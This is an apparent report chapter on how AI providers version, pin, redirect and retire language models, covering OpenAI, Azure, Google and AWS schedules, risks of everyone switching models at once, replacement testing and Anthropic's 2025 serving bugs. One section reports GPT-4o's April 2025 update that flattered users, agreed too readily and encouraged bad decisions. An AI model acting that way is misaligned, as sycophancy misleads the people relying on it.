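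One of the four models, *gpt-4o-mini-tts*, turns text into speech. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users complained that its December snapshot didn't follow instructions properly and said they still needed the one from March 2025. Customers who had pinned the March snapshot avoided the problem, and customers on the alias could switch back to it by changing one name in their code. OpenAI had planned to shut down the March snapshot on 23 July 2026, but its current calendar lists 6 January 2027 as the shutdown date for both snapshots.

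Some aliases point to whatever model ChatGPT is currently using. OpenAI released one of these, *chat-latest*, on 5 May 2026 and had changed the model behind it four times by 7 October, at intervals of three to nine weeks. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. In *Feature Request*, another forum thread, researchers asked for a dated version of a similar alias, *gpt-5-chat-latest*, so that the model wouldn't change after they had published results from it. OpenAI shut down that alias in July 2026.

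OpenAI's newest models don't have dated names. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has the snapshot *gpt-5.5-2026-04-23*, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* and *GPT-6 Astra* each list a single undated name as the model's default snapshot. OpenAI may intend these names to stay fixed, as Anthropic does with *claude-sonnet-4-6*, and it did give GPT-6.1 Sol a new name when it released that model a week after GPT-6 Sol. But customers can no longer tell from the name alone whether they have pinned a fixed version.

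### How many projects leave their models unpinned

*LLM Code Smells* reports that 381 of 692 open-source projects (55%) had at least one unpinned model name. This was the most common of the nine bad habits it catalogues and accounted for more than half of all warnings.

The researchers searched GitHub for active projects that used language models and added others from an earlier study. Their counts for these steps add up to 592 projects, 100 fewer than the total they report. They then ran a program on the projects' 171,194 Python files to find calls to language models and flag any whose model name had no fixed version.

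To check the program, seven people labelled a random sample of 381 files without seeing its results. The program flagged 97 names as unpinned, 84 of them correctly, and missed 14 of the 98 that the labellers found.

The program examines one file at a time, so it can make mistakes when a project sets its model name in a separate configuration file. It also counts a whole project toward the 55% if it finds a single unpinned call, even in a test, so the 55% is not the share of requests that use aliases. The other 45% of projects did not necessarily pin their models, since the program may not have found a model name. Companies with private code may also behave differently from open-source developers.

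Even so, many developers evidently leave the timing to their provider. Suppose 55% of the requests to a model used its alias and the rest used older snapshots. On the day the provider moved the alias, the share of requests exposed to any fault in the new snapshot would jump from almost nothing to 55%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and they could not stay on the previous version.

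OpenAI had first tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The test on users couldn't reveal that the model was too flattering because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

Developers who used the API had more choice. When OpenAI introduced the alias *chatgpt-4o-latest* in August 2024, it said the alias would point to the latest GPT-4o model used by ChatGPT. Programs that called this alias should therefore have received the sycophantic version too, then lost it when OpenAI withdrew it.

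The April 2025 update to GPT-4o should not have affected requests for dated snapshots. OpenAI released three dated snapshots of the main GPT-4o model, in May, August and November 2024, and none in 2025. The April version therefore never had a dated name, and a request for a dated snapshot could not have reached it unless OpenAI broke its promise to keep snapshots fixed. This is an inference from how the names work, because OpenAI's changelog has no entry for the days of the update and its withdrawal.

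Developers who used the plain alias *gpt-4o* were probably unaffected too. A forum user's table from July 2026, in *Deprecation notice*, shows that alias still pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* would count these developers as unpinned, but OpenAI had not changed their model. Exposure in April 2025 depended on whether a model name was tied to ChatGPT.

OpenAI closed *chatgpt-4o-latest* on 17 February 2026, but the dated GPT-4o snapshots remained available in the API, although VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* gives the impression that GPT-4o was leaving it entirely. VentureBeat also reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training had made it especially prone to sycophancy in general. If so, developers who used the older snapshots avoided only the extra sycophancy that the April update added.

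### An earlier dispute about GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, is the best-known evidence that a model's behaviour can change between versions. The researchers gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

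The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the results didn't show that GPT-4 had become much less capable, although many readers had concluded that they did. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running unedited, and the study hadn't checked whether the code was correct without them. The prime-number test contained only primes. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking whether the numbers were prime.

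Chen, Zaharia and Zou found the fall from 52% to 10% by comparing two dated snapshots, *gpt-4-0314* and *gpt-4-0613*, so a customer who stayed on the March snapshot would have avoided it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) wrongly cites the fall as happening without a change of version.

The criticism therefore weakens the claim that GPT-4 got worse but supports the case for pinning. A program that ran the model's code directly would have broken in June even if the code was as good as before. Separately, some developers suspected at the time that OpenAI was altering the snapshots themselves.

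### Eleven closures in five weeks

Two large groups of snapshots will close within five weeks of each other, according to OpenAI's calendar:

| Shutdown date | Models | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5 pro, o3, o3-pro | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5 nano | GPT-6 Luna |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o (two snapshots), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-6 Luna |

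Customers who use an alias lose access too. The calendar lists *gpt-5* for shutdown alongside *gpt-5-2025-08-07*, and OpenAI doesn't redirect the alias to GPT-6.1 Sol. A program that calls either name will stop getting answers on 11 December unless its developer switches it to another model first.

If everyone followed the recommendations, the fleet would become much more uniform. Suppose the six December models have equal numbers of users, so that there are six effective versions. Four of the six groups would move to GPT-6.1 Sol, one to GPT-6.1 Terra and one to GPT-6 Luna. The squared shares would then be:

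(4/6)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.5

The effective number of versions would therefore fall from 6 to 2. For the January snapshots, it would fall from 5 to 1, since all their users would move to GPT-6 Luna. Across all eleven snapshots, again with equal shares, it would fall from 11 to 2.3.

The real fall is probably smaller, because a few models are likely to already have most of the users. If 60% of the December group were on GPT-5 and 8% on each of the others, the effective number would fall from 2.6 to 1.4. These calculations also assume that the old models fail independently. If they share many faults, the loss is smaller than calculated.

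The shutdowns on 23 October 2026 followed the same pattern. They included nine text models, and by the summer OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 Sol as the substitute for six of them. If the nine models had equal shares of use, following OpenAI's recommendations would have reduced the effective number of versions from nine to two.

### Why customers may not all move to the same model

During the notice period, OpenAI changed its recommended replacements for the models due to shut down in December. It gave notice on 11 June and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna during the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July, so anyone who left GPT-5 in the first four weeks must have chosen another model, such as GPT-5.5. By November, OpenAI was recommending newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, 46 days before GPT-5 mini's shutdown.

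The version a customer switches to may therefore depend on when it switches. Suppose a quarter of GPT-5's users switched to GPT-5.5 in June, a quarter to GPT-5.6 Sol in August and half to GPT-6.1 Sol in November. Together they would then be using 2.7 effective versions instead of one.

This works only if many people move early. In the study of open-source applications described earlier, four in five genuine migrations came after the old model had stopped responding. If 80% of GPT-5's users waited until December and the rest split evenly between the two earlier choices, the users would be spread across only 1.5 effective versions.

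OpenAI's tools also make customers more likely to move to the same model. Its coding agent, Codex, can now migrate a project automatically to the recommended replacement. This makes the deadline easier to meet, but a developer who uses it may never consider an alternative.

Other customers may leave OpenAI. In *Deprecation notice*, one developer threatened to move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models, and another had already found a different provider for speech. People who complain on a forum aren't typical customers, so the thread isn't evidence of how many will leave. Those who do will add some variety to the wider market, though they may all face another provider's shutdown date later.

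### Three months' notice instead of six

OpenAI's minimum of six months' notice covers only generally available models. Image models and specialised variants, such as coding models, get at least three months, while preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice for the December shutdowns but only three months' notice for the January ones, which it announced on 14 October.

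GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't fit any of the categories with shorter notice. The policy has an exception for safety or compliance concerns, but neither the calendar nor the changelog mentions such a concern or gives any other reason. For the shutdowns it announced in April 2026, OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. One user in the forum thread replied that shutting down models people had relied on for years did the opposite.

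Customers had an earlier hint on 29 January, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from ChatGPT on 13 February, and that nothing would change in the API "at this time". Customers who started preparing then would have had almost a year.

Under its 2023 policy, as a user quoted it in *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies*, OpenAI promised to keep a static version for at least three months after releasing an updated model. The current policy counts from the shutdown announcement instead, which is better for customers. But OpenAI has extended its three-month notice category, which covered only specialised variants in the summer of 2026, to image models. In November it gave three months' notice for GPT Image 2, whereas in June it had given almost six months' notice for older image models.

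Snapshots also seem to be closing at a younger age:

| Snapshot | Time from its date to shutdown |
|---|---|
| *gpt-4-0613* | 40 months |
| *gpt-4o-2024-08-06* | 29 months |
| *gpt-4.1-2025-04-14* | 21 months |
| *gpt-5-2025-08-07* | 16 months |
| *gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17* | 12 months |

These are only five models, and the last is a small one that OpenAI may find easier to replace. If the trend continues, customers will have less time on each version and will have to switch more often.

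Anthropic has promised less notice, guaranteeing in its 2025 documentation at least 60 days before it retired a publicly released model. Its identifiers are clearer than OpenAI's newest ones because it promises fixed weights for each model ID. In November 2025 it also committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't extend a pin, since preserving a model's weights doesn't mean customers can still call it.

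The length of notice affects the fleet as well as each customer. With 60 days' notice, all customers leaving a model must do so within the same two months and will probably choose from the same few replacements. Six months' notice gives customers who switch early more time to find faults in a replacement before others adopt it.

### Fine-tuned models and dedicated capacity

The count of eleven snapshots leaves out the variety among fine-tuned models, which customers make by training a provider's model further on their own examples, perhaps to write in the company's style or sort its documents. Two companies that fine-tune GPT-4o mini on different data get models that behave somewhat differently, although both inherit many of GPT-4o mini's faults.

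OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned models on the same day as their base models. When it shut down *gpt-3.5-turbo-0613* in September 2024, however, it said fine-tuned versions were not affected. Those versions appear to have lasted until October 2026, when OpenAI shut down all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Replacing a fine-tuned model is also getting harder. OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its self-serve fine-tuning service in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Customers will lose their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra don't support fine-tuning, so many customers will probably have to use the same general model as everyone else and rely on written instructions. Some may instead fine-tune an open-weight model, which they can run on their own computers with no shutdown date.

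A few customers may be able to keep using an old OpenAI model after its shutdown date. OpenAI says developers can "in some cases" arrange dedicated capacity, meaning computing power reserved for them. It publishes no price or conditions and tells interested developers to contact its sales team. This could preserve some variety among the models in use, but probably mainly at large companies.

### Testing a replacement before the old model closes

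Customers can use the notice period to test a replacement. OpenAI advises running representative requests on both the current model and the replacement, and comparing the answers, speed and cost before switching. OpenAI's list of models now includes the shutdown date of any model that has one, so developers can also have a program check for shutdowns.

Chishti and colleagues propose a more formal procedure. A company first writes what they call a production contract, which states what the model must do. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately, so that good results in one can't hide bad results in another. Finally, it sets a compatibility gate, which blocks the new model if any group falls below its required score.

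In their example, a company uses a model to write software. The model's database code must pass more than 95% of tests, all its output in the JSON data format must be valid, and none of its code may fail a security test. A new model that wrote better database code but sometimes produced invalid JSON would fail, even if its average score was higher.

They tried the method with 25 prompts on seven of Anthropic's Claude models. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, but output for tasks involving JSON did not. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript on one task that required Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data. Either change could break a program that expected the old format, much as GPT-4's formatting marks did in 2023.

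The researchers generated the answers by hand through Claude's website, where they couldn't select an exact version, and ran each prompt only three to five times. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change by Anthropic. With so few runs, ordinary variation between answers could explain it just as well.

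They don't specify how many runs a test needs, but basic probability gives a rough estimate. If a model fails on a fraction r of attempts, a tester needs about 3/r attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so a 1% failure rate takes about 300 attempts to detect. Five attempts are enough only if the model fails at least about 45% of the time.

A company can make these tests more useful by building them from its own records. A travel agency that uses GPT-4o mini to sort its email, for example, could run several thousand old emails through GPT-6 Luna and check every one that the two models sort differently, with extra attention to cancellations and refunds. Public tests and other customers' experience might not reveal a fault that affects only this agency's emails.

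Companies that keep their tests on Evals, OpenAI's testing platform, also have to move those tests at the same time as they change models. OpenAI scheduled Evals to close on 30 November 2026, 11 days before the GPT-5 shutdown, and recommends a tool called Promptfoo instead.

A gate can stop a company from adopting a bad replacement, but the old model will still shut down on the announced date. If GPT-6 Luna fails the travel agency's tests in early January, the agency has only a few days to find and test another model, whereas a failure in early December would leave several weeks.

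Moving early also lets the agency switch back. It could send 5% of its email to GPT-6 Luna in mid-December, increase the share each week, and return to GPT-4o mini within minutes if something went wrong. If it waited for the 14 January deadline, a fault that appeared only in live use would affect it at the same time as every other customer who had waited, and none of them could return to the old model.

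## Azure and Google: when the provider moves customers off a pinned model

When OpenAI shuts down a model, requests for it fail until a developer picks another one. Other providers sometimes move customers to a new model themselves, so requests keep working. Microsoft does this on announced dates for many of the OpenAI models it runs on Azure, its cloud service. Google did it in May 2025 with a Gemini model that had a date in its name, and announced the change only on the day it happened.

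### Azure's three upgrade settings

On Azure, a customer sets up a deployment, which specifies a model and a version, and its programs send their requests to that deployment. Each deployment has one of three upgrade settings, which have these effects according to Microsoft:

| Setting | When Microsoft names a new default version | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade once a new default is available | Moves to the new default | Moves to the current default |
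| Upgrade once the current version expires | Stays | Moves to the next available version |
| Never upgrade | Stays | Stops working |

Microsoft tells customers about a new default at least two weeks in advance. According to an older Microsoft guide, *Working with Azure OpenAI models*, the automatic upgrades then take place within two weeks. Customers with provisioned deployments, who pay for reserved capacity, get no automatic upgrades and have to migrate their deployments themselves.

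The first setting produces a mix of versions only if Microsoft changes the default. In April 2026 Microsoft still listed the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the default, although a November 2024 version had been available for more than a year, so a customer who started on the August version would have stayed on it under any of the three settings.

A generally available model normally lasts 18 months on Azure and closes to new customers after 12. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one by then. Customers who want to move sooner have to choose a replacement themselves.

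Customers have much less choice in Azure's government clouds, which typically support only one version of each model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. Pinning can therefore keep government customers on different versions for a month at most.

### GPT-4o on Azure in March 2026

In January 2026 Microsoft notified customers that it would retire the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 31 March. According to the notice, reproduced in *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API* (Mamidgi, 2026), GPT-5.1 would become the replacement on 9 March, and deployments with automatic upgrades would move "during the weeks prior to retirement".

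A customer who had chosen to upgrade only at expiry could therefore lose GPT-4o up to 22 days before it expired. Only the "never upgrade" setting kept GPT-4o until it expired, and then the deployment stopped working.

Microsoft later postponed the retirement for most types of deployment. A Standard deployment processes requests in one region, while Global Standard can send them anywhere in the world and Data Zone Standard keeps them within a larger area. The final dates were:

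| Deployment type | May and August 2024 versions | November 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Upgrades from 9 March, retirement on 31 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| Global Standard and Data Zone Standard | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| Provisioned | 1 October 2026, no automatic upgrade | 1 October 2026, no automatic upgrade |

The postponement split GPT-4o's retirement between two dates six months apart, but all the remaining customers shared the second date. Other models were due to retire soon afterwards. In June, Microsoft's schedule had nine text model versions, including GPT-4.1 and o3, retiring between 1 and 16 October.

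The March upgrades covered eight regions, seven in the United States and one in Sweden. Microsoft upgrades deployments region by region, but it stated in its April documentation that there was no schedule for any specific region. Customers could therefore know the three-week period but not their own date. By May, Microsoft was promising to publish the upgrade schedule in advance.

Upgrading regions on different dates works like a vendor's staged rollout. Suppose Microsoft had upgraded one region every three days from 9 March, and all eight regions had the same number of deployments. A fault noticed on 14 March would have reached two regions, or 25% of the deployments, as long as Microsoft then paused the remaining upgrades. If Microsoft had upgraded every region on the same day, the fault would have reached all the deployments.

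Customers in the first regions also had longer to switch back. Azure keeps an old version available until it retires, so a customer upgraded on 9 March would have had three weeks to return to GPT-4o, while one upgraded on 30 March would have had one day.

Testing the replacement before the upgrades was awkward because Azure didn't yet offer GPT-5.1 as a Standard deployment in any region. Customers had to test it on another deployment type, such as Global Standard. A hospital that used Standard to keep patient data in one region might have had to test with invented records. The Microsoft moderator who answered Mamidgi warned that GPT-5.1 followed system messages more strictly and differed somewhat in reasoning and response length, and recommended testing any output that had to be in JSON.

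Some regions weren't part of the March upgrades. On 14 April, Fernando was still running GPT-4o on Standard deployments in Australia and couldn't find out what would replace it (*Azure OpenAI Australia East Standard*, 2026). Fernando didn't specify the version, which could have been the November one.

Customers have less protection on preview models, which Microsoft doesn't recommend for live products. Microsoft can upgrade these models with 30 days' notice, and customers can't choose to stay on the old version. Its June schedule listed six preview versions of OpenAI's chat models for retirement on 29 June, all with the same replacement, *gpt-chat-latest*. If the six had equal numbers of users and everyone took the replacement, the effective number of versions would fall from six to one in a day.

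### Different closing dates at different hosts

Several cloud companies often host the same model, and they don't always close it on the same day. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, closed over a period of more than seven months:

| Where customers used Claude 3 Haiku | Closing date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | 20 April |
| Google Cloud | 23 August |
| AWS Bedrock, main regions | 10 September |
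| AWS Bedrock in Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo | 13 November |
| AWS Bedrock in Canada | 27 November |

The dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. None of these hosts offered to move customers to another model automatically, so requests failed at each host after its closing date.

If half of Haiku's users had been on Anthropic's API, 20% on Google Cloud and 30% on Bedrock, no more than half could have lost the model on any one day. Bedrock customers also had almost five months to learn from the problems of people who had already replaced Haiku with newer models.

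Customers couldn't easily switch hosts when Anthropic closed Haiku. Google Cloud had limited the model to existing customers from 23 February, four days after Anthropic gave notice. AWS stopped accepting new users in its main regions on 10 March, and from 10 June it let Anthropic charge the remaining users more.

AWS may also withdraw an old model from customers who haven't used it for 15 days. A company that kept Haiku on Bedrock only as a backup could have lost access to the model by the time it was needed, unless the company had sent occasional requests.

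AWS promises at least six months between declaring a model "legacy" and closing it, but its table shows only 31 to 43 days for the later closures of Haiku in regions such as Seoul and Canada.

Other models have also closed on different dates at different providers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet closed at Anthropic on 19 February 2026 and at the data company Snowflake on 28 April, according to Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026). Anthropic closed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, but AWS plans to keep it until 8 April 2027. Under Microsoft's June schedule, GPT-5 was due to close on Azure eight weeks later than on OpenAI's calendar, and GPT-4.1 three months earlier.

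Azure also keeps fine-tuned models longer than OpenAI does. Microsoft lists 1 October 2027 as the closing date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini, more than eight months after OpenAI closes its own.

These differences may shrink because some hosts now follow the developer's dates. AWS's *Model lifecycle* applies OpenAI's terms, including its notice periods, to GPT-6.1 Sol and sets no separate minimum. Anthropic's dates also apply on the cloud platforms it operates itself, including Microsoft Foundry and one of its two services on Google Cloud. If most hosts did this, customers who had spread their work over several clouds would lose a model on all of them on the same day.

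### Google's redirects of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released *gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25*, a paid preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 4 April 2025. On 6 May it released a newer preview, *gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06*, and pointed the old name at the new model. Mamidgi's notice had given Azure customers over two months to prepare, but Google, according to 9to5Google, announced that the old version "now points to the most recent version" and that developers didn't need to do anything.

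Developers who had missed the announcement could learn of the change from the *modelVersion* field in each Gemini API response, which now read 05-06 when they requested the 03-25 model. One paying customer posted such a response in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The customer had been getting cut-off answers for a week and had spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code.

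Others in the thread noticed a change in quality. One company's internal tests were now failing in many cases, and another developer's comparisons of legal texts had stopped working. One user, though, thought the new version followed instructions better. The complaints show that the change broke some working products, but not which model was better overall.

The redirect didn't cover a free experimental version, *gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25*, which still served the original March model, as a user confirmed in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). Google soon paused free access to that version, citing high demand.

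The March model also remained on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. A developer in the *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* thread tested this by sending the same requests to both dated model names at the lowest randomness setting and comparing the text, word probabilities and lengths of the answers. The results were completely different, so the two names still led to different models on Vertex. Google's customers therefore kept or lost their pinned model depending on which Google service they used.

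People who used Gemini through other companies' products had less choice. In *Discussion of gemini-2.5-pro-05-06*, a user of the code editor Cursor asked how to get the March version back, and another user replied that Google redirected requests automatically.

Google formally replied to the complaints after eight days, according to the forum thread's updated title. But in June, a participant wrote that Google still hadn't clarified what its model names meant or whether developers could rely on them.

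In Google's defence, the name included the word "preview", and providers promise little for previews. Microsoft also warns that the weights of its preview models can change, but it promises 30 days' notice before upgrading them, and Google gave none. Developers couldn't choose a stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro either, because Google didn't release one until 17 June. The date in the name also suggested a fixed version. Google had used undated "latest" aliases for earlier models since at least 2024, and could have used one here for customers who wanted the newest preview.

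Google gave some notice before the next redirect. In June it announced that the 05-06 preview would end on the 19th, two weeks after it released another preview, 06-05. Developers objected in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025). Several found the new model less accurate or too slow, and one said that repeating their tests would cost thousands of dollars. Google agreed to a delay, but went ahead with the redirect on 26 June, a week later than planned.

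On that day Google pointed both older names at the stable version, *gemini-2.5-pro*. This was the same model as the 06-05 preview, according to Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*. A program on the Gemini API that never changed its model name would have used three models in 2025:

| Period | Model behind *gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25* |
|---|---|
| 4 April to 6 May | The original March model |
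| 6 May to 26 June | The 05-06 preview |
| 26 June to the scheduled shutdown on 2 December | The stable version, the same as the 06-05 preview |

Even with notice, some customers discovered the June redirect from its effects. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer reported that the answers had become less detailed and less often correct, and that they resembled the stable version's. The reply confirmed the redirect and referred the customer to the change log.

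### Google's notice periods and access rules in 2026

Google still redirected a preview model in 2026, but it gave customers 11 days to test the replacement first. On 26 February it announced that it would shut down *gemini-3-pro-preview* on 9 March, and on 9 March it pointed that name at *gemini-3.1-pro-preview*.

Google's release notes show similarly short notice for other previews that year:

| Model | Announcement | Shutdown date | Notice |
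|---|---|---|---|
| *gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-25* | 15 January | 17 February | 33 days |
| *gemini-2.0-flash* (stable) | 18 February | 1 June | 103 days |
| *gemini-3-pro-preview* | 26 February | 9 March | 11 days |
| *gemini-2.5-flash-lite-preview-09-2025* | 10 March | 31 March | 21 days |
| *gemini-robotics-er-1.5-preview* | 14 April | 30 April | 16 days |

Only the entry for *gemini-3-pro-preview* mentions a redirect. For *gemini-2.5-flash-lite-preview-09-2025*, Google told developers to use another model. A customer on a preview model therefore can't be sure whether its requests will fail or continue after the shutdown date.

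An alias can also point to a preview model. On 21 January 2026, Google switched *gemini-pro-latest* to *gemini-3-pro-preview*. Unless Google moved the alias again before 9 March, customers who had pinned that preview and customers who used the alias all changed to Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same day. On Google Cloud, by contrast, the automatically updated alias always points to the latest stable model, according to documentation quoted in *Silent Updates*.

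Google has also closed an older model to new users without giving a date. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, c-endo reported that requests from a new project failed, although Google's documentation listed the model as available until 16 October 2026. Google replied that it was limiting the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, to make sure it had enough capacity. It said it would serve those people "until further notice". Another user then noticed that Google had removed the October shutdown date.

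This let existing customers stay on the model longer, but new projects had to start on newer models, so the older model's share of use will probably shrink even if nobody leaves it. A company that has never used Gemini 2.5 Pro can also no longer fall back on it if a newer model turns out to be faulty.

### Errors, scheduled upgrades and redirects compared

The three ways a pin can end differ both in how easily customers notice and in how many of them change at once:

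| | Error at shutdown | Azure's GPT-4o upgrade in March 2026 | Google's redirect in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Usually weeks or months | More than two months | Announced the same day |
| What the customer's program receives | An error for every request | Answers from the new model | Answers from the new model, with its name in the version field |
| Timing | Everyone left at that host stops at once | Region by region over up to 22 days | Everyone using that name on the Gemini API changes at about the same time |
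| Next model | The customer chooses | GPT-5.1, unless the customer had already moved | The 05-06 preview |

An error from a retired model is the easiest failure to notice, but it interrupts the most customers. Suppose 10,000 programs still use an old model, and its replacement doesn't work properly for 3% of them. If the provider shuts the old model down, all 10,000 stop on the same day. If it redirects them all to the replacement at once, 300 break that day. If it upgrades them evenly over 22 days, about 14 break each day, and the provider can halt the upgrade when customers start to complain.

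A program that stops may do less harm than one that keeps running and makes mistakes. An online shop would probably prefer its chatbot to keep running on a slightly worse model. But a pharmacy that uses a model to write dosage instructions should prefer an error, since a pharmacist can then write them by hand. If the provider instead redirected the pharmacy's requests to another model, it might print wrong doses for days before anyone suspected the model.

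Errors also leave customers free to choose different replacements, whereas upgrades and redirects move everyone who hasn't acted to the same new model. This reduces the variety of models in use, even when the new model works well.

Customers can detect a redirect like Google's by having their program compare the version field in each response with the model it asked for, and stop or alert someone if the two differ. This check would have caught the May 2025 redirect on the first request, but it works only if the provider changes the field whenever it changes the model.

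## Changes beneath a fixed model name

Customers can detect a redirect to another model by comparing the version field in each response with the name in the request. But providers also change how a model behaves without changing its name or weights. Such a change can reach customers on several snapshots at once, much as CrowdStrike's channel files reached machines on every sensor policy in July 2024.

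### What a provider can change around a model

Pinning a snapshot fixes only the weights, the numbers a model uses to calculate a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Answering a request also involves a router, which sends the request to a group of servers that run the model, and sampling code, which uses the probabilities to pick one token at a time until the answer is complete. Safety classifiers may also check the request, the answer or both for forbidden content.

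| What can change | What it does | Who gets the change |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Chooses the servers for each request | API customers and users of the provider's own products |
| Safety classifiers | Block or flag some requests and answers | Both groups, sometimes with different settings |
| Sampling code | Picks each token | Both groups |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many digits the calculations keep | Both groups |
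| Default reasoning effort | Sets how much the model thinks if nobody specifies it | Mainly product users, since API customers can set their own |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts | Mainly product users, since API customers write their own |

The text a product adds to a user's question can be much longer than the question. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) intercepted the requests that several command-line tools send to their providers. By default, Anthropic's tool added a 17,766-character system prompt and descriptions of 30 tools. OpenAI's Codex added a 21,335-character prompt. A company that calls the API directly sends none of this text, so its programs aren't affected when a provider rewrites these prompts.

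The same model can also behave differently at different hosts. *Silent Updates* notes that Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Hosts can store a model's weights at lower precision (with fewer digits), which makes the model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. Of the seven hosting companies in the survey, only Together AI published the precision it used for each model.

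### Three bugs at Anthropic in August and September 2025

In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to complaints that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Willison quotes him as saying that every server loaded the same frozen model file and ran the same software, so he saw no possible source of drift. In 2025, three bugs in the software around Anthropic's models made several of them worse.

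The table follows Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025):

| Bug | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September |
| Faulty server setting corrupted some answers | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 25 to 28 August |
| The same faulty setting | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Sampling code dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | From about 26 August, with rollbacks on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

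The routing bug sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

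The router also tended to keep a conversation on the same servers, which concentrated the harm in fewer conversations. Suppose a company holds 1,000 conversations of 20 messages each. If the bug affected 0.8% of messages at random, about 150 conversations would contain at least one bad answer. If every misrouted conversation instead stayed misrouted throughout, the bug would affect all 20 answers in only eight conversations.

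The corruption bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third bug was a latent fault that Anthropic itself triggered. In December 2024, the company had noticed that its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes dropped the most likely token when a customer set randomness to zero. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that prepares code for the chip) converted some steps to 32 bits, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most likely. Anthropic added a workaround.

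In August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Under certain conditions, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same request could work once and fail the next time.

Customers on different versions had these problems at the same time because the models shared servers, settings and sampling code. Pinning Opus 4, released in May 2025, kept a customer off Opus 4.1, released in August, but both models produced corrupted answers on the same four days. The sampling bug that affected much newer models probably also affected Opus 3, released in March 2024.

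The choice of host made a much larger difference. The corruption and sampling bugs didn't affect Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The routing bug did, but Anthropic says it affected no more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A customer that sent half its requests to Bedrock would have been far better protected than one that split them between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's API.

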